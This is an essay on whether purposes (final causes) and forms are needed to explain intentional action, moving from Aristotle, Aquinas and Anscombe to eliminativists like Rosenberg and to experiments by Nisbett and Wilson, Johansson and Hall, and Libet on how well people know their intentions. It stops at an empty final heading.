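# Whether final causes and forms are needed to explain intentional action and moral responsibility

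## What final causes and forms are, and who says action needs them

People usually explain what someone did by giving its purpose, for example that she crossed the road to catch a bus. Philosophers in the line of Aristotle (384–322 BC) call the purpose of an act its final cause. They also hold that acts and things have forms, which make them the kinds of acts and things they are. Philosophers of mind and action have long disputed whether either notion is needed to understand human action. The dispute also matters to moral philosophers, because people blame one another for what they do on purpose and mostly excuse what merely happens to them. Natural-law philosophers, who base right and wrong on human goods that reason can know, tend to think purposes and forms are indispensable. At the other extreme, a few philosophers think nobody has ever had a purpose, however much it seems so.

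Plato's *Phaedo* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914) contains an early and still much-quoted case for explaining action by purposes. Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, tells his friends that the philosopher Anaxagoras disappointed him by promising to show that mind arranges everything and then explaining things by air, ether and water. Socrates compares this to explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing how his bones and sinews let his legs bend. He grants that he could not do what he thinks proper without bones and sinews, but says the real causes are that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and that he thought it best to stay and take the penalty. Had he thought it better to run, he says, his bones would by now be in Megara, "carried thither by an opinion of what was best". He concludes that citing the bones confuses the cause with something the cause cannot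 do without.

The bones and sinews explain how Socrates sits but not why he is sitting there, since they would have served equally well for running away. A modern reader will reasonably want to add the brain, because what went on in it when he decided to stay would presumably have been different had he decided to flee. So the speech rules out an explanation by joints and muscles but leaves open whether an explanation by neurons would succeed.

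### Four answers to "why?"

Aristotle thought that earlier inquirers had gone wrong by using the word "cause" without distinguishing its senses. In *Physics*, he distinguishes four, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* matches each to a question. The material cause answers "What is it made out of?", as bronze does for a statue. The formal cause, a thing's shape or essence, answers "What is it?" The efficient cause answers "Where does the change come from?", and Aristotle's examples include a father (of his child) and a man who gives advice. The final cause answers "What good does it serve?" For example, when someone asks why a man is walking about, we say "to be healthy" and think we have given the cause.

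All four causes can apply to one thing. When a statue is cast, the bronze is the matter and the shape is the form. The efficient cause is the art of casting, which Aristotle thinks explains more than the particular caster does. The finished statue is the end, because the caster makes the model, prepares the mould and melts the bronze for its sake. Plato does not divide causes this way, but the division fits the prison scene reasonably well. The matter of Socrates' sitting is his bones and sinews. Its efficient cause is the tightening of the sinews or, a step further back, his decision. Its form is what makes it an act of submitting to a sentence, whereas sitting the same way in a garden would be resting. Its end is to do the better and nobler thing.

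Aristotle uses "cause" more broadly than modern English does, for anything that answers a "why" question, so health can be a cause of walking without setting anyone in motion. Nor does a final cause have to act backwards from the future, although critics have often said that it must. Someone who walks for the sake of health may die without ever becoming healthy. Ferenc Huoranszki (2023), in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, points out that a cause working backwards in time would have to exist at some time, whereas a goal may never come about. If final causation is a relation at all, he says, it holds between an agent and a *possible* result. The metaphysician Matthew Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, makes the same reply using the example of a knife, which is for cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it.

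Not every result is an end, either. In *Teleology, Intentionality, Naturalism*, Gyula Klima (2023) gives the example of someone who pours water into a glass and so drives out the air. Driving out the air is no part of a thirsty person's purpose, but it is the whole purpose of someone giving a demonstration in a chemistry class.

Aristotle links form and end because he thinks they often coincide in living things. A child grows toward being a fully developed human being, which is both what the child's form consists in and what the growth is for. Later Aristotelians use the term "substantial form" for the form that makes a living thing one thing of its kind, with its own powers. On their view, this form explains why the thing has the ends it has.

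### Three claims that travel together

Writers on both sides often conflate three claims: that people act for purposes, that a purpose is a distinct kind of cause that no arrangement of efficient causes could replace, and, most broadly, that purposes exist throughout nature because a thing's form gives it an end. A philosopher can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and many do.

Socrates' speech supports only the modest claim that people act for purposes. Its wording fits badly with the idea that purposes are a separate kind of cause, since an opinion that *carries* bones to Megara sounds like an ordinary efficient cause, something in Socrates that comes before the journey and starts it.

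Klima starts from the same speech and tries to go further with the example of a Mr Smith, found at midnight on the roof of his house in his pajamas. If Smith is sleepwalking, the explanation ends with the disturbed state of his brain. If he is wide awake and chose to be there, his movements may be exactly the same, but we also want to know why he made that choice. We are satisfied only when we hear that he saw his wife's lover escaping from her bedroom window and went up to catch him. Klima concludes that the choice determines the action and the intended end determines the choice. The example shows that an explanation of a chosen act is incomplete without its purpose. It is weaker evidence that the purpose is a special kind of cause, because defenders of the causal theory of action will complete the explanation with Smith's desire to catch the man. On their theory, a movement is intentional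 when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way.

The claim about nature at large needs different evidence. Aristotle cites the swallow's nest, the spider's web and the roots that plants send down for nourishment, all of which come about for an end without deliberation. His main argument is that front teeth regularly grow sharp, for tearing, and back teeth broad, for grinding. Calling this useful arrangement a coincidence leaves its regularity unexplained. Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built much of his philosophy on Aristotle's, generalised the point, arguing that every agent, natural or voluntary, intends some end, but only voluntary agents have to recognise theirs.

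Darwin's theory of natural selection gave Aristotle's opponent the explanation that had been missing. Animals with badly arranged teeth left fewer descendants, so the fit between teeth and food is not a coincidence, and it does not appear to be the work of a purpose either. Some Aristotelians reply that final causes were never mainly about biology. The Thomistic Institute gives the example of the phosphorus in a match head, which "points to" flame and heat although it is neither alive nor a part that serves a larger whole. Whichever side is right, one can accept Darwin's account of teeth and still think that Socrates stayed for the sake of what was noble.

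### The parties

| | People act for purposes | A purpose is a cause of its own kind | Purposes belong to nature through forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional natural lawyers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-reductive teleologists | Yes | Yes, or at least an irreducible kind of explanation | Not needed |
| Reductionists | Yes | No | No |
| Eliminativists | No | No | No |

Traditional natural lawyers follow Aquinas; Edward Feser and David Oderberg are prominent living examples. They need the claim about nature because their ethics starts from what human beings are for. In *Four approaches to teleology* (2009), Feser explains how strong the claim is by comparing Aquinas with William Paley, who inferred a divine designer from nature as one infers a watchmaker from a watch. Paley thought it wildly improbable that eyes are not for seeing, while Aquinas thought the idea made no sense, because seeing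 is part of what an eye is. Aquinas also held that only a divine intellect can sustain such ends, but Aristotle did not think one was necessary.

Other philosophers defend purposes without this ethics or theology. G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon hold that explaining an action by its purpose is not a disguised way of citing its efficient causes. Huoranszki even speaks of final causes, but holds that citing one does not imply that the end is good or the means sensible. Someone who mistakenly walks north to reach a town to the south still walks for the sake of getting there. Belief in purposes throughout nature does not require belief in forms. Tugby holds that such purposes are irreducible, but grounds them in the powers of things rather than in substantial forms.

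Reductionists think that purposes exist and consist in ordinary causes arranged in the right way. Ernest Nagel, an influential early reductionist in the philosophy of science, held that scientists may keep talking about functions and goals because they could in principle say the same things in purely mechanical terms. Many causal theorists of action take a similar view of human action.

Eliminativists deny that there is anything to reduce. Paul Churchland argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a false theory of behaviour, which neuroscience may displace. Alex Rosenberg goes further in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality*, an essay for the National Humanities Center, writing that the mind is "no more a purpose-driven system than anything else in ...".

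### Two meanings of "intentional"

An intentional action, in ordinary English, is something a person does on purpose. Philosophers also use "intentionality" to mean "aboutness", the power of minds to be about things, an idea that the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano revived from medieval thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow that can aim at different targets. The belief that snow is white is about snow, but it isn't something a person does on purpose. An intention to buy bread also has aboutness, as do hopes and fears, and intentions are only a small group among the states that have it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the connection between aboutness and intending "peripheral".

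What people aim at depends on how they think of it. In Klima's example, Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta but had spent his life trying not to marry his mother, though they were the same woman. Traditional natural lawyers see a deeper connection between purpose and aboutness. In *Finality revived*, Oderberg (2017) treats the aboutness of thoughts and the powers of physical things as two kinds of action for an end. Huoranszki separates purpose from aboutness. He thinks spiders and bees plainly act for ends, but finds it incredible that they represent their goals to themselves. If he is right, a creature could act for a purpose without thinking about anything.

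### Where Feser and Rosenberg agree

The most devout defender of final causes in this debate and the most thorough denier of them accept the same conditional. Feser (2013), in *Eliminativism without truth, Part I*, states it and credits Rosenberg with seeing it too. It has two assumptions:

- A good scientific explanation mentions no purpose as "an inherent and irreducible feature of the natural order".
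- Only what science tells us is real is real. (Both men call this scientism.)

They say it follows from these that human purposes, the aboutness of thought, and the meaning of words are all unreal. The argument covers aboutness because Feser (2011), in *Reading Rosenberg, Part V*, understands it as directedness toward an object, and thinks a world without final causes has no directedness of any sort.

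Rosenberg accepts the assumptions and therefore the conclusion. Feser rejects scientism because he thinks the conclusion is incoherent. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that Feser often associates, or conflates, the mechanical picture of nature, which leaves out forms and ends, with scientism, reductionism, materialism and naturalism. The distinctions matter here because a naturalist who thinks that nature is all there is, but that the sciences do not give a complete inventory of it, does not accept the second assumption.

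A reductionist can grant both assumptions and still reject the conditional. Together the assumptions rule out irreducible purposes, so they rule out Socrates' purpose only if it would have to be irreducible, which a reductionist denies. An anonymous reader made this point under Feser's post, saying that purposes remain as reducible features of nature. Similarly, physicists explain heat by the motion of particles that are not themselves hot, without concluding that nothing is hot.

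Rosenberg's own argument has the same gap. He writes for the National Humanities Center that if the physical facts fix all the facts, then physics rules out purposes altogether, in human affairs as well as in biology. But the physical facts can fix the facts about purposes without eliminating purposes, which is what a reductionist believes. Rosenberg is more tentative in his earlier book *Darwinian Reductionism*, which Feser quotes. He says there that nobody has yet explained how a brain could have aboutness of its own, and he doubts that natural selection could produce it. This doubt is a prediction about neuroscience, and a reductionist may predict the opposite.

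Feser answers that reducing purposes to ordinary causes amounts to eliminating them. Ludwig Feuerbach held that God is a projection of the human mind, and it would be silly to call him a theist with a reductive account of God. The comparison is fair up to a point, but heat is a competing example. Nearly everything people believed about hot stoves was still true after physicists explained heat as molecular motion, whereas almost nothing that believers say of God would be true if Feuerbach were right. Which case purposes resemble depends on how much of what people believe about acting for a reason, and about deserving blame for it, would still be true if a purpose were an arrangement of ordinary causes.

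## What people are aware of when they act for a purpose

The most obvious reason for believing in purposes is that people seem to have them and to know what they are. A woman running for a bus can say at once why she is running, without inferring it from her own movements. If a scientist told her that she had no purpose, she would probably trust her own answer over the scientist's. Nearly all defenders of purposes rely on this awareness at some point, and eliminativists have to explain it away, so it matters what exactly she is aware of.

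### Aquinas on knowing the end

Aquinas thought that people who act for an end must know the end. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the moral part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he considers the objection that an end cannot be a cause, because a cause comes before its effect and an end comes last. (Spinoza later made a similar objection about time order.) Aquinas replies that the end happens last but the agent intends it first, and that it counts as a cause because the agent intends it. The woman catches her bus after running for it, but she intends to catch it from the start.

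For an end to work in this way, the agent must have it in mind. Aquinas accepts this for people who act on their own account. He sets aside cases where it fails, such as a man stroking his beard while thinking hard about something else, because the movement does not come from deliberation and so is not a properly human action.

In the sixth question, titled *The voluntary and the involuntary* on New Advent, Aquinas explains how much the agent has to know. An animal such as a lion perceives the stag it is after and goes for it at once. A human being also knows the thing *as* an end and knows how a given act would help to reach it, so he can think it over and then pursue it or not. Aquinas calls this perfect knowledge of the end and holds that only acts that come from it deserve praise or blame. "Perfect" describes how much the knowledge covers, so people can have it and still be wrong about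 their ends.

### Anscombe on knowing without looking

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked how a person's knowledge of what she is doing differs from an onlooker's. She compared it with the way people know how their limbs are arranged. Someone whose knee is bent usually knows it without looking and without working it out from a tingle in the knee. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, and she thought people know their own intentional actions in the same way. A woman writing her name with her eyes shut can still say what she is writing.

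Knowing something without observation is not enough to make it intentional, since people also know in this way that a leg jerked as they were falling asleep. Anscombe therefore adds the test of whether a certain sort of "Why?" question applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates three sorts. If I say the cafeteria is serving french fries and you ask why, you may want my evidence (I saw the sign). If you ask why the lights went out, you want a cause, such as a blown fuse. If you ask why a man walked out of a lecture, you want his reason, perhaps that he needed coffee. On Anscombe's view, an action is intentional when the question about reasons applies to it. The question does not apply if the person can truly answer that she did not know she was doing it.

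Anscombe also thought that an agent's knowledge relates to the facts in an unusual way. She imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on her book, Michael Thompson (1998) explains that if a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopper's list. Anscombe calls it "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Aquinas.

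In *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, John Schwenkler develops the suggestion that "cause" here means formal cause. His example is a woman called Vashti, who is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and getting her daughter's breakfast. These four descriptions are of the same behaviour, and each gives the purpose of the one before. On this reading, Vashti's own understanding of how the movements fit together makes them a single action.

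If Anscombe meant that agents *always* know what they are intentionally doing, she claimed too much. Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once. He cannot tell whether the last copy has come out until he checks, yet if it has, he made it intentionally. Speaks mentions a weaker principle that survives the example, that anyone who acts intentionally is doing *something* he believes he is doing. The man with the carbon paper at least knows that he is writing. But Speaks sees no way to answer the objection that people can deceive themselves about why they are acting. He also points out that someone who falls over from dizziness may know without observation both that she is falling and why, although she is not falling on purpose. Schwenkler accepts that agents make mistakes and often have to look at what they are doing. He thinks their knowledge of their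 actions is still special because it helps to bring those actions about.

### The runner and the regress

People normally know what they are trying to do without having to find out, and Schueler uses this fact against eliminativism. In *Interpretative Explanations*, he imagines running away from attackers, in his usual way, along the road where he runs every evening. An acquaintance who sees him pass is right about all his movements but wrongly thinks he is running for exercise.

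Schueler's first argument contrasts purposes with electrons. The only reason to believe in electrons is that theories that mention them explain electricity, chemical bonds and much else, so physicists would drop electrons if a better theory did without them. Eliminativists expect us to drop purposes too once neuroscientists can explain how people move. But the runner has the purpose of escaping, and having a purpose normally includes being aware of it. He did not infer it as the best explanation of what his legs were doing. So a better explanation of his movements would not remove his reason for thinking that there are purposes, because that reason does not depend on how well purposes explain anything.

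He supports this by imagining an alien who watches human beings and suspends judgement on whether they have purposes. She could then deny that they do and still consistently believe that she has purposes herself. An eliminativist cannot exempt her, because a finished neuroscience is supposed to cover everyone, including the person who accepts it.

The second argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that people know their own purposes only by working them out, as an onlooker would.
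2. Working something out is itself something people do on purpose.
3. Someone who acts on purpose normally knows what the purpose is.
4. So while the runner is working out why he is running, he normally knows that this is what he is trying to do.
5. But by the first step he can know that only by working it out, which is a further purpose that he must also work out, and so on without end.

People must know some of their purposes without working them out, because working out every purpose would take an endless series of inquiries. Otherwise, Schueler says, we would be mere observers of our own motions and noises, "forever trying to figure out what we ourselves were doing".

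Neither argument implies that people are infallible about their purposes. Schueler grants that a man might sincerely believe he was jogging when his real purpose was to get away, and even that his conscious reasoning might be the same whichever purpose he had. This is an awkward concession, because it means the man cannot always tell from his conscious thoughts which purpose he has. People may still usually be right about their purposes, but not simply because they are directly aware of them.

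### Could everyone be wrong about having purposes?

Danny Frederick (2012), in *Critique of an Argument for the Reality of Purpose*, starts from the same weakness. He agrees that "purpose", unlike "electron", was not invented to explain anything. But he thinks it is theoretical in another sense, as every concept is, because people can misapply it. Someone who thinks she sees a tree will change her mind if it walks away. In one experiment, psychologists briefly showed people a black four of hearts, and they reported seeing an ordinary red one or a four of spades. They misperceived the card without making any inference. We likewise see other people's movements as purposeful without inference, and we are sometimes wrong, as when a woman who seems to be waving is shooing away a bug. Frederick asks why people could not make the same kind of mistake when they look inward, and even be wrong that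 they have purposes at all.

Frederick compares such a mistake to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal. People who know that the lines are equal still see them as unequal but discount what they see. Similarly, people might still feel that they act for purposes even after neuroscientists had shown that they do not. Frederick also suggests why evolution might have produced the error. A simple false theory of behaviour could predict well enough for daily life and need less brain power than a true one, just as NASA engineers plan space flights with Newton's physics although Einstein's has replaced it.

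The Müller-Lyer illusion is a good model for the mistake of the man who thinks he is jogging, but a poor one for the mistake eliminativists allege, which is thinking that anyone has ever had a purpose. The two lines do have lengths, only not the lengths they seem to have, and the woman with the bug had a purpose, though it wasn't to greet anyone. People correct such mistakes by applying the same concept more carefully, using a ruler or taking a second look. No amount of care in applying the concept of purpose could reveal that nobody has ever had one.

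Frederick has examples of concepts that apply to nothing. Medieval people saw mental disturbance as possession by demons, and there were no demons. Schueler could answer that people believed in demons only because demons seemed to explain things, whereas they did not come to believe in their own purposes that way. Frederick responds that where a concept comes from does not settle whether it applies to anything, and this seems right. Even if babies are born ready to see purposes everywhere, it would not follow that there are any.

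One might still object that the lines can look different from how they are, but nobody can seem to himself to have a purpose without having one. Some mental states plausibly do work this way. Nobody could be wrong in thinking that things seem some way to him, because the mistake would itself be a case of things seeming some way. But the runner's impression that he is trying to escape is not itself an attempt to do anything, so a creature that never attempted anything could in principle have it. Frederick's eliminativist, who denies only purposes, can therefore speak of an illusion of purpose. It is harder for Rosenberg to do this because he also denies aboutness, and an illusion is ordinarily a state that presents something as being so when it is not. In a footnote to *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) asks readers to take "illusion" as describing behaviour that fails to match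 the environment.

Frederick has shown, then, that a general error about purposes is conceivable, but not that it is likely. He acknowledges that there seems to be no successful explanation yet on which people who thought they were acting on purpose were not, and says that an eliminativist will reply that the research is at too early a stage. Experiments have shown that people can be wrong about their own reasons, but a mistake about which reason someone acted on is again like a mistake about which line is longer. Most of what anyone believes could conceivably be false, and that is not normally a reason to stop believing it.

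The regress argument is weaker than it first looked. It establishes only that people do not normally work out their own purposes, and Frederick accepts this but denies that they must therefore be right about them. The second step is also a problem, because it is true only of working things out in the ordinary sense, as one works out a crossword clue. A person's visual system arrives at the distance of a tree without anybody setting out to calculate it, and a brain might arrive at "I am running away" in a similar way. That would be a sort of inference with no purpose behind it, so the regress would never start.

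The argument refutes the idea that people deliberately investigate all their own behaviour, but few eliminativists need that idea. It is a bigger problem for their frequent claim that scientists have worked out a great deal about the brain. If working something out is a thing people do on purpose, eliminativists cannot mean that claim in the ordinary sense.

### Does understanding come down to images?

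The runner's purpose is to get away from his attackers, so he must be able to think about getting away. If no thought is about anything, his report of his purpose is false, however sure he feels. Rosenberg grants that everyone, eliminativists included, feels that thoughts are about things, but he denies that this feeling is good evidence that they are.

Rosenberg invites readers to try an experiment on themselves, using an example from two philosophers who oppose his view, Terence Horgan and John Tienson. Someone reads aloud "dogs dogs dog dog dogs", and most people at first hear no meaning in it. Once they learn that "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow", they hear the words again and understand that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson say that the second experience has a content that the first lacked. Rosenberg says that the two experiences differ only in the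 series of mental images that ran through the listener's mind. He makes the same claim about "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can mean either that relatives who visit can be boring or that going to see relatives can be.

Rosenberg tells his readers not to trust introspection when it finds meaning, but then asks them to trust it when it finds only images. He could defend this as a way of neutralising his opponents' evidence, since introspection that contradicts itself supports neither side. But he also remarks that the images may vary from person to person, which seems to me to weaken his case. If one listener pictures beagles, another pictures printed words, and both understand the sentence, then their understanding cannot consist in the images, because they do not share them.

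Feser raised an objection of this kind to earlier work of Rosenberg's, which he accused of confusing thoughts with images. Any mental image of a triangle has particular features, such as being black and isosceles, whereas the concept of a triangle covers every possible triangle. The image also doesn't determine what it represents. A black triangle could stand for triangles in general, only black triangles, a dunce cap or a triangular UFO. The same is true of images of words. A German who thinks that snow is white may hear "Schnee ist weiss" in his head, while an English speaker can hear "Snow is white" in hers and be thinking about a pale intellectual named Snow.

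This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding a sentence is just having the right images. But Rosenberg can accept much of it. He thinks that nothing in a feeling or an image makes it about anything, and he points out that the same inner sounds can lead to different behaviour on different occasions, so that observers credit them with different meanings. Feser agrees that an image by itself has no definite meaning, but he concludes that thinking must be something other than having images, because people do think about triangles in general. Rosenberg concludes instead that people do not think about anything. The triangle argument therefore works only for readers who are sure they have the concept of a triangle. Most of us are, with some reason, since students regularly follow proofs about *all* triangles from a diagram of one. A reductionist will add that having the concept may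 be an ability to reason and sort things in certain ways, which a brain might well have.

Anscombe's followers would say that Rosenberg looked in the wrong place. Schwenkler quotes Sebastian Rödl's remark that knowledge "has no 'phenomenology'", meaning that it does not feel like anything. On this view, we should not expect to find Vashti's knowledge that she is making breakfast among her passing images or sensations. But defenders of purposes who accept this view can no longer point to a special feeling as proof that they have purposes.

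### Spinoza's diagnosis

Spinoza's seventeenth-century explanation of the first-person case rejects much less of it. In the *Ethics*, he says that people think themselves free because they notice what they do but are "ignorant of the causes by which they are determined". In a letter he gives the examples of a baby who believes that it freely wants milk, an angry boy who believes the same of his desire for revenge, and a drunk who believes that he freely decides to say things he will later regret. Each knows what he wants but not what made him want it, and so supposes that nothing did.

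Scholars usually take this as a point about free will. Leonardo Moauro argues in *Argumenta* (2025) that Spinoza also meant to explain away the sense of acting for something good. In an early work, Spinoza had said that people first judge a thing to be good and then desire it. In the *Ethics*, he says instead that people judge a thing to be good because they already want it, and that they want it because they, like everything else, strive to go on existing. According to Spinoza, the runner's striving to stay alive sets him running and also makes escape look good to him, though he may think that he runs because escape is good.

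Spinoza's account is easier to believe than Rosenberg's, partly because most people have noticed that food looks better when they are hungry. But a judgement sometimes seems to change a desire, as when a thirsty man learns that the water is poisoned and stops wanting to drink it. Spinoza can reply that the man's striving to stay alive attracted him to the water before and repels him now. I doubt that the man could tell which explanation is right by attending to his own mind, since both predict that he will notice the same things.

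Spinoza's view that we judge things good because we want them, if right, is a bigger problem for Aquinas than for some other defenders of purposes. Aquinas holds that the will's object is the good, so a thing has to strike a person as good before he wills it. Huoranszki does not require an end to be good, so he could accept Spinoza's order and still say that the man runs in order to escape. Spinoza accepts that the runner knows what he wants. He objects that the runner, noticing no causes behind his wanting to escape, concludes that there are none.

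### What kind of cause?

Similarly, the runner's awareness that he is running to get away doesn't imply that he is aware of his purpose as a separate kind of cause, one that no arrangement of efficient causes could amount to. People who defend final causes from their own experience are tempted to make this inference. But a man can know that he is thirsty without knowing whether thirst is a state of his brain, and concentrating on the thirst will not tell him.

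Aquinas argues, without appealing to introspection, that an agent who was not fixed on some particular effect would not do one thing rather than another. A reductionist can accept this and say that a desire, acting as an ordinary efficient cause, fixes the agent on that effect. Schueler thinks that explanations by purpose are irreducible, but he bases this on the claim that the jogger and the fugitive could match in every movement and every causal connection between movements. The fugitive is not aware of this possible match while he runs. Schwenkler says in a note that he cannot discuss how an agent's knowledge, considered as a formal cause, is related to final causes.

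Eliminativists have the same gap in their argument. Rosenberg needs our ordinary awareness of purpose to be an illusion, so it must misrepresent something. If the runner were aware of his purpose as an irreducible kind of cause, a complete neural explanation of his movements would show that he was mistaken. But if he is aware only that he is running to get away, then neuroscientists who traced the running to a process in his brain might only have discovered what his purpose consists in, and he would have been right about why he was running.

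## Experiments on how well people know their own intentions

Hardly anyone in the dispute over first-person awareness thinks that people are always right about their purposes. Since the 1970s psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for cases where people are wrong, and several of their results have become standard evidence in arguments against purposes and free will. The experiments test for different kinds of mistake. People might be wrong about which purpose they had, like Schueler's man who runs from attackers and thinks he is jogging. They might know their purpose but be wrong about when they formed it. Or they might be wrong that they had any purpose, which is the mistake eliminativists think everyone makes all the time.

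### Asking people for their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a sham consumer survey in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually looking worried that the interviewer might be mad. In a similar survey, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also tended to prefer the ones on the right.

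In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example that came to mind of things such as detergents. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the learned pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they had said Tide, students answered that it is the best-known detergent, that their mothers use it, or that they like the box. Nearly all of them could remember the word pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said they might have had an effect.

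Nisbett and Wilson think that people who give such reasons are applying common-sense theories about what influences people, as an outsider would, rather than looking inward. The best evidence for this is a study in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. The experimenters cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said that it had added to the effect. Readers of the shortened version predicted that the description would have made the scene more moving, and their predictions closely matched the other group's reports. Those who had read the description apparently knew no more about its effect than those who were guessing.

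These studies do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also grant that people sometimes report their reasons correctly, but attribute this to a common-sense theory that happens to fit the case. The experiments are much weaker evidence for this explanation than for the errors themselves, because mistakes like those in the stockings study do not show how people arrive at correct reports.

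A shopper in the survey was trying to pick the best pair, as the interviewer had asked, and nothing suggests that she was wrong about that aim. She was wrong about what influenced her choice. Position influenced her as an efficient cause, but choosing the right-hand pair was no part of her aim. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, makes the related complaint that sceptics about introspection confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding. People might be aware of their deciding and still have to guess at its causes.

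This reply works well for the stockings experiment but less well for another that Nisbett and Wilson discuss. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views. Students who believed they had freely chosen to do this tended to move toward the view in the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said they had held the same view then as now. Students who had not gone through this had no trouble recalling their old opinions. The mistaken students were wrong about what they had recently believed, not about some hidden influence. If people can misremember their own opinions after a week, they can presumably misremember their aims too.

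### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson's method could show that shoppers as a group were wrong about the reasons for their choices, but not which shoppers were wrong, since some may have chosen the right-hand pair because they liked it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that could identify individual errors. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

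Participants spotted 46 of 354 switches at once, or 13 percent. The figure rises to at most 26 percent if everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something is counted. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often than people who had two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Independent raters found the explanations for switched faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations for real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

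Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the face in the photograph they were holding, so these could not have been their reasons for choosing the other one. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen. One praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn. That person was presumably reporting the real reason for the choice, and had failed only to notice that the photograph was wrong. Many of the other explanations were too general for the experimenters to assign to either face.

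In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's research, which they thought nobody had carried on. The method comes closer than the stocking study to showing that a person was mistaken about their purpose. But the participants knew they were trying to pick the more attractive face. They were wrong about which face they had picked, and therefore sometimes about why they had picked it.

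Followers of Anscombe could add that her claim was about what people know while they are acting, and that these reports came afterwards. This reply has some force, but her own "Why?" test relies on people's answers, which they mostly give after the event. *Freeing the Will from Neurophilosophy* (2024), a Thomist article in the journal *Religions*, accepts her test but requires the answers to be both sincere and truthful. It treats a made-up reason as a sign either that there was no voluntary action or that something has masked the real reason. The people in the face experiment pointed voluntarily, so on this view their made-up reasons must have masked the real ones, yet they gave those reasons sincerely. A person's honest and confident answer to "Why did you do that?" therefore does not prove what her purpose was, even to her.

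Choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched, probably depends on how much the choice matters, and a choice between strangers' faces matters very little. But the effect is not confined to faces. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions, and reports that in earlier experiments many people missed the switch even when researchers allowed for how attentive and engaged they were.

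### Libet's clock

The most famous experiment on intentions is about their timing. By the 1960s researchers had discovered that a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, can appear on the scalp a second or more before a person moves at a time of his own choosing. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after this change begins.

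Six college students took part, though one student's brain recordings were mostly too poor to use. Each student watched a spot of light go round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After the spot had made one full turn, the students flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, ideally without planning, and then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm registered when the muscle became active. The readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably in a single trial, so the researchers averaged the brain recordings over each series of 40 movements.

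| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series where the student had planned some of the movements | 1,025 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series with no planning | 535 milliseconds |
| Student becomes aware of wanting to move | about 200 milliseconds |
| Student becomes aware of moving | about 85 milliseconds |

(In five other series without planning, the potential began only about 270 milliseconds ahead.)

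The students thus seemed to feel themselves moving before the muscle became active, which might raise doubts about how accurately they used the clock. As a control, the researchers had them time a faint pulse to the skin of the hand in some series, and on average the students placed it about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for that error would put the awareness of wanting to move about 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active, which would slightly lengthen the gap between the start of the readiness potential and that awareness.

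Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start even a spontaneous movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it. They drew more cautious conclusions from this than many who have cited them. After becoming aware of the urge, a person still had 150 to 200 milliseconds to call the movement off, and some students in the experiment reported feeling an urge, letting it pass and waiting for another. Libet and colleagues also wrote that their results did not rule out conscious control over actions that people deliberate about beforehand.

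If they were right, then someone who takes the felt decision to be the start of the process is wrong about when it started. But none of the students was wrong about what he was doing or what he was doing it for. This would fit Spinoza's example of the drunk, who knows what he wants but not what made him want it.

### Drifting noise

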